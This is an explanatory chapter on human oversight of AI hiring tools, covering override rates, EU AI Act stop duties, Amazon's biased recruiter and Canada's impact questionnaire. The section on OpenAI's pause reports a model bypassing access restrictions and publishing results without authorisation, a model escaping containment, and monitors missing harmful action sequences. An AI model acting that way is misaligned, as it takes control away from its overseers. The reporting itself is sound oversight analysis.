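*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites a study by Hoffman and colleagues (2018) of 15 service-sector firms. Managers who appeared to make more exceptions to the results of a hiring test hired worse workers on average. This association may not be causal, since some managers may have made exceptions because they had few good applicants. Still, it counts against the idea that more overriding means better oversight.

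### What to measure when rejected applicants disappear

An employer needs to know what share of the wrong recommendations its reviewers correct (30 per cent for Anna) and what share of the correct ones they reverse (about 1 per cent). It also needs a baseline. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing people working alone with people who see a prediction, with and without a rationale tied to evidence, and checking whether reviewers defer to the software more for some groups or kinds of job than for others. The employer should also include the software's unreviewed results in the comparison, to find out whether reviewers improve on them.

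All of this requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and in hiring the employer can see only the mistakes it made about people it hired, because it has no data on how the others would have performed. When the haulage company hires ten supervisors, it learns within months if one is hopeless and the tool and the recruiter both misjudged him. It never learns whether the applicant ranked 212th would have been the best. A company can therefore have excellent figures while its tool rejects hundreds of good applicants.

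The Joint Research Centre avoided this problem because every applicant had done the sums before anyone chose between them, so the researchers knew how well the rejected ones would have performed. An employer can do something similar by giving a short work test, such as planning a day's deliveries, to a random sample of applicants whatever their score. The employer then learns how a low-scoring applicant handles that task, but not whether she would stay for three years or get on with the drivers.

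A cheaper method is to have an experienced recruiter, who can't see the score or the first decision, assess a random sample of files again. The company then investigates the disagreements. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, a sample of 50 files will contain about five errors, which is too few to show that a reviewer who catches two is worse than one who catches three. The company would have to combine results from many vacancies. The second recruiter may also share the software's biases and so confirm its mistakes.

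A large employer could go further and interview, or even hire, a few randomly chosen low-scoring applicants. This is the most direct test, but it is hard to justify to a depot that urgently needs to fill its only vacancy.

Some checks don't require knowing who would have done the job well. The company can compare how often its recruiters override low scores for men and for women with similar files, or for applicants with and without a career gap. If a recruiter overrides low scores twice as often for men as for women, somebody should read the files to see whether they contain a good reason.

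## Stopping a system: OpenAI's pause of an internal model

If the haulage company's own checks show that its ranking tool marks down everyone who has taken parental leave, correcting individual files won't be enough. Somebody has to stop the tool and then deal with the rejections that applicants have already received.

### Four powers that people often treat as one

When a company claims that people remain in control of a system, it may have any of four powers in mind:

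- **Setting aside one output.** This is the override that the drivers' cases were about, and it helps one person at a time.
- **Pausing a function.** The company switches off automatic rejection letters, while the tool continues to confirm receipt of applications and sort them by depot.
- **Halting the system.** The tool no longer scores, ranks or sends anything.
- **Undoing what the system has done.** The company reopens rejected applications, corrects its records and writes to the people affected.

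A company can have one of these powers without the others. For example, its software may have an override button beside every score but no switch that turns scoring off.

Pausing a function disrupts less work than halting the whole system, so managers will probably do it sooner. But it helps only if the fault is confined to that function. If the company stops the letters but keeps using the faulty scores, the recruiter still reads from the top of a bad ranking.

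A wrongful decision gets harder to undo as time passes. An applicant wrongly rejected on Monday can still come to an interview on Wednesday. A month later, the company has filled the vacancy, and she may have accepted a worse job elsewhere.

### What the provider builds and the deployer arranges

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The provider must enable this "as appropriate and proportionate", so the Act doesn't prescribe one kind of switch for every product.

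The Act doesn't define a safe state either. For a shift scheduler, it could mean that the last confirmed roster stays in force, so that workers keep their shifts. For a ranking tool, it should at least mean that unprocessed applications stay open and no letters go out after the halt. A tool that rejected every unscored application would not be in a safe state, even if it stopped quickly.

Under Article 14(3), a provider can build oversight measures into the system before release, where technically feasible. It can also, or instead, identify measures suitable for the deployer to put in place. A vendor might build the switch and specify in its instructions that the employer must have someone available to use it whenever the tool is running. The Act leaves employers free to organise their own staff, so they decide who that person is.

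In a non-binding guide, AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, divides the paperwork similarly. The provider describes how to interrupt the system, and the deployer documents how much autonomy it gives the system and the procedure for that level of autonomy. AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation whether people approve each action beforehand or only check afterwards.

### When an employer must suspend use

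Article 26(5), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the employer's own duty to stop a system. It applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that using a high-risk system according to its instructions may cause it to present a risk, so the deployer doesn't have to prove a fault first. The deployer must then suspend use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

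Under *Article 79* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the Act takes its definition of "risk" from EU product safety law and applies it to health, safety and fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. The definition covers potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. One odd score would not normally qualify, but a tool that systematically marks down people who took parental leave very probably would.

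The words "in accordance with the instructions" leave a gap in Article 26(5), which doesn't literally require the haulage company to suspend the tool if the company caused the fault by ignoring the manual. The company would be breaching its separate duty to follow the instructions, and stopping would still be sensible, but a manager who wanted to carry on could use the wording to justify it.

Authorities can act too, though more slowly. If an authority evaluates a system and finds that it doesn't comply with the Act, the authority must require corrective action, withdrawal or recall within at most 15 working days. The employer's duty to suspend matters so much because a tool that sends 600 rejections an hour for eight hours a day would send 72,000 in that time.

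None of this binds employers yet. Council of the EU (2026), the adopted text of the Digital Omnibus on AI, postpones both articles to 2 December 2027 for employment systems. The exemption for older products also covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers. An employer using an unchanged older tool may therefore have no stop button and, under this Act, no duty to suspend use. Data protection and discrimination law would still give the employer good reasons to suspend it.

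### How OpenAI paused its model

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) how it stopped one of its own systems. The system was a general-purpose model that can work on a problem for hours or days without supervision, and it had recently disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff was using it under monitoring.

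While working on its tasks, the model sometimes bypassed restrictions on its access to other systems, and it once published results that it should have posted only internally.

The company's tests before deployment had not caught this behaviour. OpenAI had designed them for models that work for shorter periods, and many of its controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of actions that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore found the reason to stop the model by watching it in use.

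OpenAI then paused internal deployment, so staff lost access to the model. OpenAI does not name the person or team that made the decision, or give dates for the first incident or the pause. An employer that wants to copy the arrangement can't tell from this account how long the decision took, or whether the people who noticed the problem could stop the model themselves.

Stopping the model did not undo what it had already done. It had published its results as an entry in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record entries cite it, including one produced by a model from Anthropic, a competitor. The published information was a useful technical improvement. If it had been a list of rejected job applicants, closing the page would have helped those people very little.

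### What OpenAI required before restarting

Before it restored access, OpenAI made four changes:

- It wrote new tests based on the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. The user then examines the session and may let it continue if the alarm was false.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

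The company then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention since the restart several weeks earlier.

This sequence is sensible, and better than restarting the model with only a promise to be careful. But the evidence that it worked is thin. OpenAI gives no numbers, and it judged the severity of its own model's actions. One action in the low-severity group could have interrupted a lot of other work if it hadn't timed out, so a stricter judge might have rated it more severe. The replays also tested the safeguards mainly against failures OpenAI already knew about, but the original problem was that its tests had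 missed unfamiliar ones.

Heath (2026) reports in the TIME article *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that by mid-August the company had paused work on training its most advanced models, after an unreleased model escaped the restricted environment meant to contain it. This may have been a different model from the one in the July account, so the escape doesn't prove that the new safeguards failed. But an organisation that restarts one system successfully learns little from that about the next one.

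### Why the need to stop and the legal class differ

OpenAI's employees used the model, but OpenAI did not use it to hire or manage them. A system for solving mathematical problems doesn't fall within Annex III's employment use cases just because employees use it.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an internal model could still be high-risk if the company's documentation invited staff to use it for anything, including ranking job applicants. Using the new monitor's records to rate how carefully each employee supervised the model could also create a problem, because the company would then be evaluating workers. Whether the Act applies to a US company's internal tool depends on where the company uses the tool and its output.

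Still, a model like this could do a lot of damage without being a high-risk employment system, and so could much simpler software. The filter exempts the haulage company's interview scheduler from the rules in Articles 14 and 26. But if a time-zone fault sends thirty applicants to interviews at the wrong hour, the company still needs to stop the scheduler that afternoon.

Some high-risk systems, by contrast, are easy to stop. If a recruiter runs the ranking tool once for each vacancy and sends all the letters herself, she can stop it by closing the program. How much a system needs a stop mechanism in practice depends less on its intended purpose than on how fast it acts and whether its actions take effect before anyone sees them.

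### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon's withdrawn recruiting model is the best-known case from hiring. In October 2018, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the project, that the company had been building software since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The developers had trained it on CVs from the previous ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 they had realised that it did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

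Amazon's engineers changed the software so that it treated those terms neutrally. They could not be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and by early 2017 the company had disbanded the team.

Today such a tool would clearly fall within point 4(a) of Annex III, unlike OpenAI's model. OpenAI wanted to use its model again after the pause, so it had to decide what would make a restart acceptable. Amazon didn't need a restart test because it abandoned its software when it saw no reliable way to repair it.

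It is unclear whether Amazon had any recruiting decisions to correct. Reuters' sources said that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied solely on them, while Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The hiring experiments show that recruiters can follow a biased recommendation even when they don't rely on it exclusively. If the sources were right, some women may therefore have lost interviews because of the tool, and withdrawing it did not help them.

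More than a year passed between the discovery and the end of the project. That delay is defensible for software still in development, because engineers need time to try repairs, but it would be far too long for a tool that was already rejecting people.

### Two thousand letters

Suppose a retailer hiring for Christmas uses a tool that sends 600 rejections an hour. One morning an update makes the tool read every blank field on the application form as a "no". Somebody notices after three hours, and stopping the tool takes another twenty minutes. At that rate, it sends 2,000 rejections between the update and the stop.

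The tool sends 1,800 letters before anyone notices and another 200 while people are trying to stop it, 2,000 in all. The total is the hourly rate multiplied by the combined time it takes to notice and stop the tool, so the retailer can work out which improvement would help most.

| Arrangement | Letters sent |
| --- | --- |
| As described | 2,000 |
| Stopping takes 5 minutes instead of 20 | 1,850 |
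| Someone notices after 1 hour instead of 3 | 800 |
| Both improvements | 650 |
| The tool holds every letter for 4 hours before sending it | 0 |

Noticing the fault sooner helps much more here than a faster stop button, which makes little difference because most of the damage happens before anyone thinks of pressing it. The retailer could have the software raise an alarm when the hourly rejection rate is well above normal. That would probably catch this fault, but not one that rejected the usual number of people for the wrong reasons.

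The best arrangement in the table is also the least disruptive. Applicants lose nothing if a rejection arrives four hours later, and the retailer can delete the 2,000 waiting letters. But somebody has to be able to stop the outgoing mail separately from the scoring, because halting only the scoring won't stop letters already in the queue.

Without the delay, the retailer has to undo the rejections. Suppose the tool wrongly rejected 400 of the 2,000 applicants, and the retailer doesn't know which ones. Reading all the files at three minutes each would take 100 hours. Running them through the corrected tool would be quicker, but the retailer would be trusting a product that had failed that same day, so a recruiter should at least read a sample.

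The retailer could also write to everyone at once and withdraw the rejections. That would be quick and honest, but 1,600 people would get their hopes up and then receive a second rejection. It is probably better to tell all 2,000 that there was a fault, give a date by which they will hear the result, and keep interview places free until then.

All this depends on records. Article 26(6) requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the retailer needs a contractual right to obtain them quickly. The retailer has a separate problem with Article 22 of the GDPR, since nobody reviewed these rejections before they went out.

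### What makes stopping impractical

The example's twenty-minute figure applies if somebody knows how to stop the tool and is willing to do it. Stopping it can take much longer in several ordinary circumstances.

The most serious is having no other way to do the work. If the haulage company has cut its planning jobs, a manager who halts the scheduler on Thursday has to draw up next week's roster for 140 people herself. She may reasonably decide that a flawed roster is better than none. AESIA pairs immediate deactivation with a business continuity plan for restoring the process the system supported. For a scheduler, the plan could be as simple as saving a copy of each confirmed roster outside the software and repeating last week's pattern until the fault is fixed. For hiring, it could mean postponing the closing date and telling applicants why.

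Most employers use such software through a browser, while the vendor hosts it. Closing the browser may not stop the vendor's servers from processing applications and sending letters. If the only way to stop them is to contact a support desk in California that opens at 9 a.m., a fault that starts at 9 a.m. in Hamburg will run for nine hours, which at the retailer's rate means 5,400 letters. An employer should therefore ask before buying whether it can halt processing for its own account without the vendor's help.

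Conversely, a vendor that discovers a fault may halt the product for all its customers at once. That may be the right decision, but every customer then needs its fallback on the same day, without warning.

Unclear authority causes a different kind of delay. Suppose a recruiter notices something strange in a hiring tool and tells her manager, who asks the IT department, which replies that the tool belongs to human resources. Each of them has a reason to wait, because anyone who stops the tool by mistake visibly holds up hiring, but if they all wait too long, nobody can say who should have acted sooner.

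Giving several people the power to pause, and only one or two the power to restart, would reduce this delay. A mistaken pause holds back an hour or so of the retailer's letters, which it can send later, but a mistaken restart could lead to another 2,000 wrongful rejections. The company also has to accept some false alarms without blaming anyone, especially as the AI Act, unlike the Platform Work Directive, doesn't protect overseers from punishment for doing their job.

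Finally, software acts between checks. A manager who reviews the tool's work at five o'clock can't prevent what it did at ten. With an AI agent that opens mail, searches for information and sends invitations, even frequent checks may miss a problem if each step looks harmless. OpenAI addressed this with a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause it. A recruitment team could more simply require a person to approve each batch of, say, 200 rejections after seeing how they are distributed. That person might see nothing unusual in one rejection for a blank field, but would probably notice 150 in the same batch.

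AESIA does not particularly recommend letting high-risk systems act first and having people check afterwards, because the effects on fundamental rights can be hard to reverse. A rejected applicant, for example, may stop waiting as soon as she has read the letter.

### Rehearsing a stop

An untested stop mechanism may not work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in another incident at OpenAI in September. Most employers lack OpenAI's technical resources, so they have even less reason to assume that their vendor's switch will work the first time.

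For part of a rehearsal, AESIA suggests that a provider could build a "forced error" mode into its product to plant known errors. The agency would allow this only in a test environment, because a deliberate error in the live system could become a real one. Employers can use the mode before they introduce the system and later for training.

Such an exercise shows whether people notice a fault, but not whether they can stop the tool. The retailer could combine the two in one morning:

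1. The organiser puts a fault into the test system without telling the recruiters what it is, and notes when somebody reports it.
2. The person who reports it follows the normal procedure, with no help from the project team.
3. The organiser notes when the tool stops scoring and when the last letter leaves the queue.
4. The recruiters work without the tool for two hours, and count how many applications they get through.
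5. Somebody uses the logs to list everyone the fault affected.

The retailer can use the measured times in the calculation above. If the team takes fifty minutes to notice and forty to stop the tool, a real fault would produce 900 letters. The retailer can then decide whether to improve the procedure or hold the letters for longer.

A test system may lack the live system's mail queue or its connection to the vendor, so the retailer should also halt the real tool briefly at a quiet time. It should repeat the exercise after major updates and when the people authorized to stop the tool change jobs. If the tool runs at night, the retailer should hold one rehearsal outside office hours.

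The rehearsal should include the restart, for which Article 26(5) sets no conditions. OpenAI's replay is a useful example, and a replay is easier with a scoring tool. OpenAI could not be sure that its model would repeat the same actions, but many scoring tools always give the same CV the same score. The retailer can therefore rerun the affected applications and see exactly which results change. It should also rerun some applications that the fault did not affect, because a repair can introduce new errors.

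After a real fault, the retailer could restart scoring first and leave the automatic letters off for a few days while recruiters compare the results with the files. The person who approves the full restart should not be someone whose hiring target is slipping. This rule is easier to agree on in advance than after a week of manual work, when most of the team will want the tool back.

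## Canada's impact questionnaire and an assessment scaled to the harm

The time an employer spends on reviews, records and rehearsals should depend on how much harm a system can do. Canada's federal government judges this with a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, launched in March 2019 and compulsory for new systems since April 2020, requires departments to complete the assessment before they use software to make or support certain decisions. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, and many of the required safeguards depend on the level.

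The government has revised the directive and the assessment several times. The latest amendment to the directive listed in the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* was made on 24 June 2025, when the government also added more detailed questions to the assessment. The current scoring rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated 28 May 2026.

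### Which systems the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions and no private employers. It applies to *administrative decisions*, which are official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, these include appointing people to public service jobs and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. Federal employees have the same protection as members of the public. One of the guide's examples is software that screens CVs to decide which applicants get an interview.

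A system is in scope if it gives an official a score, a recommendation or a summary during the decision process, even if the official makes the final decision. A program that summarises a CV is therefore clearly covered in Canada, though it is a difficult case under the AI Act's filter.

The directive also covers software that isn't AI if it replaces or assists human judgement. Checking that an applicant has filled in every field is clerical and so out of scope. Applying an age limit set by regulation is also out of scope. If a federal department used the haulage company's script that rejects anyone without a driving licence, the script would probably be out of scope where the law requires a licence for the job. It would probably be in scope if a manager had decided from experience that supervisors ought to drive, because the guide includes rules that people developed using their own judgement.

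### The questions and the points

The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about *mitigation*, meaning the measures a department takes to manage the risk.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What the questions concern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, effects on disadvantaged groups |
| System | 9 | 17 | What it can do, who built it, who is accountable |
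| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, how long they last, whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, accuracy and bias |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted and what it did with the answers |
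| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, audit trails, ways to challenge a decision, privacy |
| **All mitigation** | **41** | **77** | |

The risk points add up to a *raw impact score*. Data can add slightly more points than the effects on people can. A system with every available point for impact and for the kind of decision, and none for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 35.5 per cent, which is only Level II, "moderate impact". No real project would score zero in the other four areas, but a department with tidy data and simple software can still get a middling score for a system that does serious harm.

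### What each level requires

The four levels and their score ranges did not change in the recent revisions. The last two columns below follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Typical effects | Human involvement | Approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
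| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | People intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision | The deputy head, the department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | As for Level III | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

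Other duties increase with the level. At Level II, the department needs documentation on how the system works. At Level III, staff must also take training courses. At Level IV, staff must repeat the courses, and the department must be able to verify that they did.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the latest amendment, kept the division between the two lower and the two higher levels. It added that people should be able to override the system even at the lower levels, and that they should check its decisions or recommendations for accuracy at the higher levels. It also proposed that departments record overrides and complaints and use them to correct problems. The wording adopted in June 2025 may differ.

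### How mitigation lowers the level

If a project earns at least 80 per cent of the available mitigation points, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise, the raw score does not change.

Suppose a department gives 95 of a possible 169 risk points to software that ranks job applicants. That is 56.2 per cent, which puts the software at Level III. If the department earns at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, it qualifies for the deduction, and the score falls by 14.25 to 80.75, or 47.8 per cent, which is Level II. With fewer than 62, it gets no deduction and the software stays at Level III.

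That single point matters because, under the 2023 text, the department at Level II no longer needs the deputy head's approval or a person to make the final decision.

The deduction can change the level only for projects near a boundary. A Level III project can drop to Level II only if its raw score is below about 59 per cent. A raw score of 60 per cent falls to 51 per cent and stays at Level III. A department also gains nothing from its first 61 mitigation points, so a department with good audit trails and a proper appeals procedure may get the same result as one with neither.

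Rewarding mitigation is still defensible because it gives departments a reason to set up these measures before they launch a system, and because a system that keeps good records and lets people appeal is less dangerous than one that doesn't. But the reward may include permission to remove the human decision-maker, who might have been one of the reasons for the good score.

The AI Act doesn't allow this exchange. However good the haulage company's safeguards are, its ranking tool remains high-risk and the company still has to provide human oversight.

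### An interview scorer at Level I

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the questionnaire, completed it for its own hiring tool. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* cover a pilot with about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs.

Candidates record spoken answers to set questions. Software from a company called Knockri transcribes the answers and looks for mentions of particular work-related behaviours. A candidate who mentions six of the ten behaviours listed for a question, for example, scores 60 per cent on it. The overall score is the average across the questions.

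The project received 33 risk points and 37 mitigation points. A deduction for mitigation lowered the risk score to 28, which placed the tool at Level I. At that level, the directive required no peer review, notice to candidates or staff training, and it would have allowed decisions without direct human involvement.

The result was probably very close. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* gives maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. The form doesn't state which maximums applied, but its questions and deduction are consistent with these. If they did apply, the project needed 37 mitigation points for the deduction and had exactly 37. Without the deduction, it would have scored 33 out of 126, or 26.2 per cent, which is Level II. The deduction lowered the score to 22.2 per cent.

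Two of those 37 points were for allowing people to override the system. If the older maximums applied, the override alone was enough to keep the tool at Level I. Another point was for a privacy impact assessment that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still expected to complete in April 2024. The Secretariat has since published its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*, but the tool received the point before the assessment was finished.

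Several of the risk answers are also doubtful:

- **Personal information.** The Secretariat answered that the system would not use personal information as input. The input is recordings of candidates' voices, and elsewhere in the form the Secretariat itself calls these recordings personal information.
- **Judgement.** It answered that the system would not make assessments requiring judgement or discretion, though the software assesses how well people's accounts of their work match a list of desirable behaviours.
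- **Economic interests.** It expected little or no effect, because the number of vacancies stays the same whichever selection method an employer uses, and because it assumed that many candidates already had jobs. That is true of the labour market as a whole. A candidate who loses an executive post because of a transcription error has lost the salary all the same.

Five more risk points would have raised the score above 25 per cent even after the deduction, so different answers to these questions might well have changed the level.

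The pilot's safeguards went beyond what its impact level required. An HR adviser was to review every candidate, whatever the score. Candidates could choose an in-person assessment instead, ask about their score and challenge it, and HR staff could listen to the recordings. The Secretariat also planned to have people rate a sample of interviews independently and compare the results. A separate Government of Canada guide, *Artificial intelligence in the hiring process*, requires hiring managers to look for biases and barriers in any assessment method before using it.

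The low score shows that the questionnaire left most of these protections to the department's goodwill, not that candidates were treated badly. The level on the form would not prevent the Secretariat from later ending its review of every candidate to save time, although the Secretariat would have to update the assessment because the system's role had changed.

### When a department scores its own project

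The people who complete the questionnaire usually want the project to go ahead. This can affect the score even when they answer honestly, because many answers require judging whether an effect is "moderate" or "high", and the lower answer means less work for them.

Departments must choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question, which makes the problem worse. This rule is cautious for mitigation questions, because an unproven safeguard gets no credit. But it isn't cautious for risk questions, because a department that doesn't know whether its decisions are reversible gets the same score as one that has checked and found that they are.

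Outside experts might catch a score that is too low, but the 2023 text requires peer review only from Level II upwards. A project that wrongly scores itself at Level I therefore avoids the people most likely to notice the error. The consultation draft proposed that peer reviewers examine the questionnaire as well as the system, which would help at the higher levels but would not catch projects wrongly scored at Level I. Having someone outside the project check a random sample of Level I forms each year would be an inexpensive remedy.

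A great advantage of the Canadian approach is that departments must publish the completed form. The objections above are possible only because the Secretariat published its answers and its reasons for them. Anyone can find other assessments through Canada's *Open Government Portal*, including one for an AI assistant meant to clear a backlog of federal pay cases. New York's hiring law and the EU's register of exempted systems give outsiders much less to examine.

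The World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group, reports that the officials in charge of the questionnaire call it a work in progress. Revisions have raised the maximum for mitigation from 46 points to 77 and the maximum for consultations from 2 to 10. A project with 37 mitigation points would now fall far short of qualifying for the deduction, although the questions have changed too much to rescore the interview tool.

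### What an EU employer has to assess

The haulage company doesn't have to calculate a score like Canada's, but EU law has three duties that are easy to confuse.

The first is the *data protection impact assessment* under Article 35 of the GDPR. An organisation must complete one before processing personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The ranking tool falls under Article 35, which specifically includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of personal aspects, such as profiling, when it is the basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

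Even if a recruiter's careful review takes the company's decisions outside Article 22, it doesn't remove the need for an Article 35 assessment, because Article 35 isn't limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Where appropriate, the employer must ask the people affected or their representatives for their views. If the risk would still be high despite the planned measures, the employer must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The GDPR does not require the employer to publish the assessment, so a rejected applicant will rarely see it.

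Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. It doesn't require their agreement, though national law may give a works council a say. Job applicants aren't yet workers, but they are covered by Article 26(11), which requires deployers to inform people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. For employment systems, both duties apply from 2 December 2027.

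The third duty, the *fundamental rights impact assessment* in Article 27 of the AI Act, does not apply to most private employers that use hiring tools. The article covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use certain systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city council that uses software to rank job applicants must complete the assessment, but a haulage company that only carries goods for businesses does not have to. A private hospital probably must complete one even when it is hiring accountants, because the article refers to the kind of organisation and not to the job.

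Where the duty applies, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The organisation may build on an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating it. A private employer could find it useful to answer the same questions voluntarily, since they cover discrimination and complaints more directly than Article 35 does.

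None of these duties specifies exactly how much oversight an employer needs. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends in a checklist for automated decisions that oversight be proportionate to the risk. High-risk processing needs "more formalised, robust, and fail-safe" oversight, while lighter arrangements may be enough for other processing.

### Three uses compared

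The haulage company can use the Canadian questions without calculating a score. It should let the most serious answer determine how closely it examines a system, so that good data can't compensate for a grave effect on someone's income. It should treat an unknown answer as a bad one until somebody finds out. Someone who doesn't depend on the project's success should read the result.

The table applies this to the interview scheduler and the ranking tool described earlier, and to an AI agent for the company's self-employed couriers, who accept customers' delivery jobs through an app. The agent reads delivery records and complaints, and suspends a courier's account when it finds signs of fraud.

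| | Interview scheduler | Applicant-ranking tool | Agent that suspends accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class under the AI Act | Listed use, exempt through the filter | High-risk: it evaluates and profiles applicants | High-risk: it evaluates couriers' behaviour and interrupts their work |
| Role of the output | Proposes a time and plays no part in choosing candidates | Orders the files, and in effect decides for anyone whose file nobody opens | Takes effect immediately, with no human decision |
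| Severity and reversibility | A missed interview, which the company can usually rebook | A lost chance of a job, reversible until somebody else gets it | Lost income from the first day; back pay comes too late for this month's rent |
| Evidence that challenge works | Applicants who report a problem get a new time before interviews end | Independent checks of random files show that recruiters correct wrong scores | Records show who objected, how soon a person answered and which suspensions ended as a result |
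| Means of stopping | Pause the invitations and telephone people instead | Halt scoring, hold unsent letters and read the files by hand | Remove the agent's permission to suspend, then restore accounts |
| Resulting safeguards | A telephone number in every invitation and a weekly look at failed bookings | Data protection assessment, notice to applicants, trained recruiters with enough time, checks on low-ranked files, delayed rejections | Data protection assessment, notice to couriers, and a person who hears the courier and decides before any suspension |

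The company can write up the scheduler on one page, because the worst likely outcome is a missed interview, which a telephone call can fix. A fault could still be serious for someone who needs a sign language interpreter, so the weekly check should include those bookings.

The ranking tool needs much more work, mainly because the people it harms don't know about it. A courier notices at once that his account is closed, but the applicant ranked 212th gets the same letter as everyone else. Complaints are therefore nearly useless as evidence of whether the tool works, so the company has to look for mistakes itself.

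Where the Platform Work Directive applies, a person must make any decision to suspend an account, so the company has to restrict the agent to reporting suspicious accounts. The directive also treats this kind of processing as likely to be high-risk under Article 35 of the GDPR. Platforms must ask workers and their representatives for their views during the impact assessment required by that article, and give the representatives the result.

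The company also needs enough people to review the agent's reports properly. If it can't hire them, it can have the agent report only the stronger cases.

Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires notice to "workers", a term the Act doesn't define, so the company might say that self-employed couriers aren't included. That argument would gain it little, because Article 26(11) requires notice to anyone about whom the agent makes or assists a decision.

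### An answer that changes the class and one that doesn't

The company should ask whether the scheduler uses anything about applicants besides the times when they are free. At present it doesn't. If the vendor adds a function that predicts who will fail to turn up and books a second person into the same slot, the software will be using personal data to evaluate applicants' reliability. That is profiling, so the filter no longer applies and the software becomes high-risk, even if the prediction is accurate and a recruiter approves every double booking. The company then has to inform applicants and assign competent people to oversee the system, and it probably needs a data protection assessment.

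For the ranking tool, the company should ask how long it has to correct a wrong rejection. If it keeps some interview places free for two weeks after the rejection letters go out, a recruiter can check low-ranked files in that time and invite anyone the tool misjudged. If interviews begin the next morning and the depot hires by Friday, checking afterwards is of little use, so somebody has to read the files before the letters go out. The tool is high-risk in both cases, so only the safeguards change.

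A Canadian department would get points for the same answer about reversibility. If the system's score is near a boundary between levels, those points could change its level and therefore whether a person has to make the final decision.
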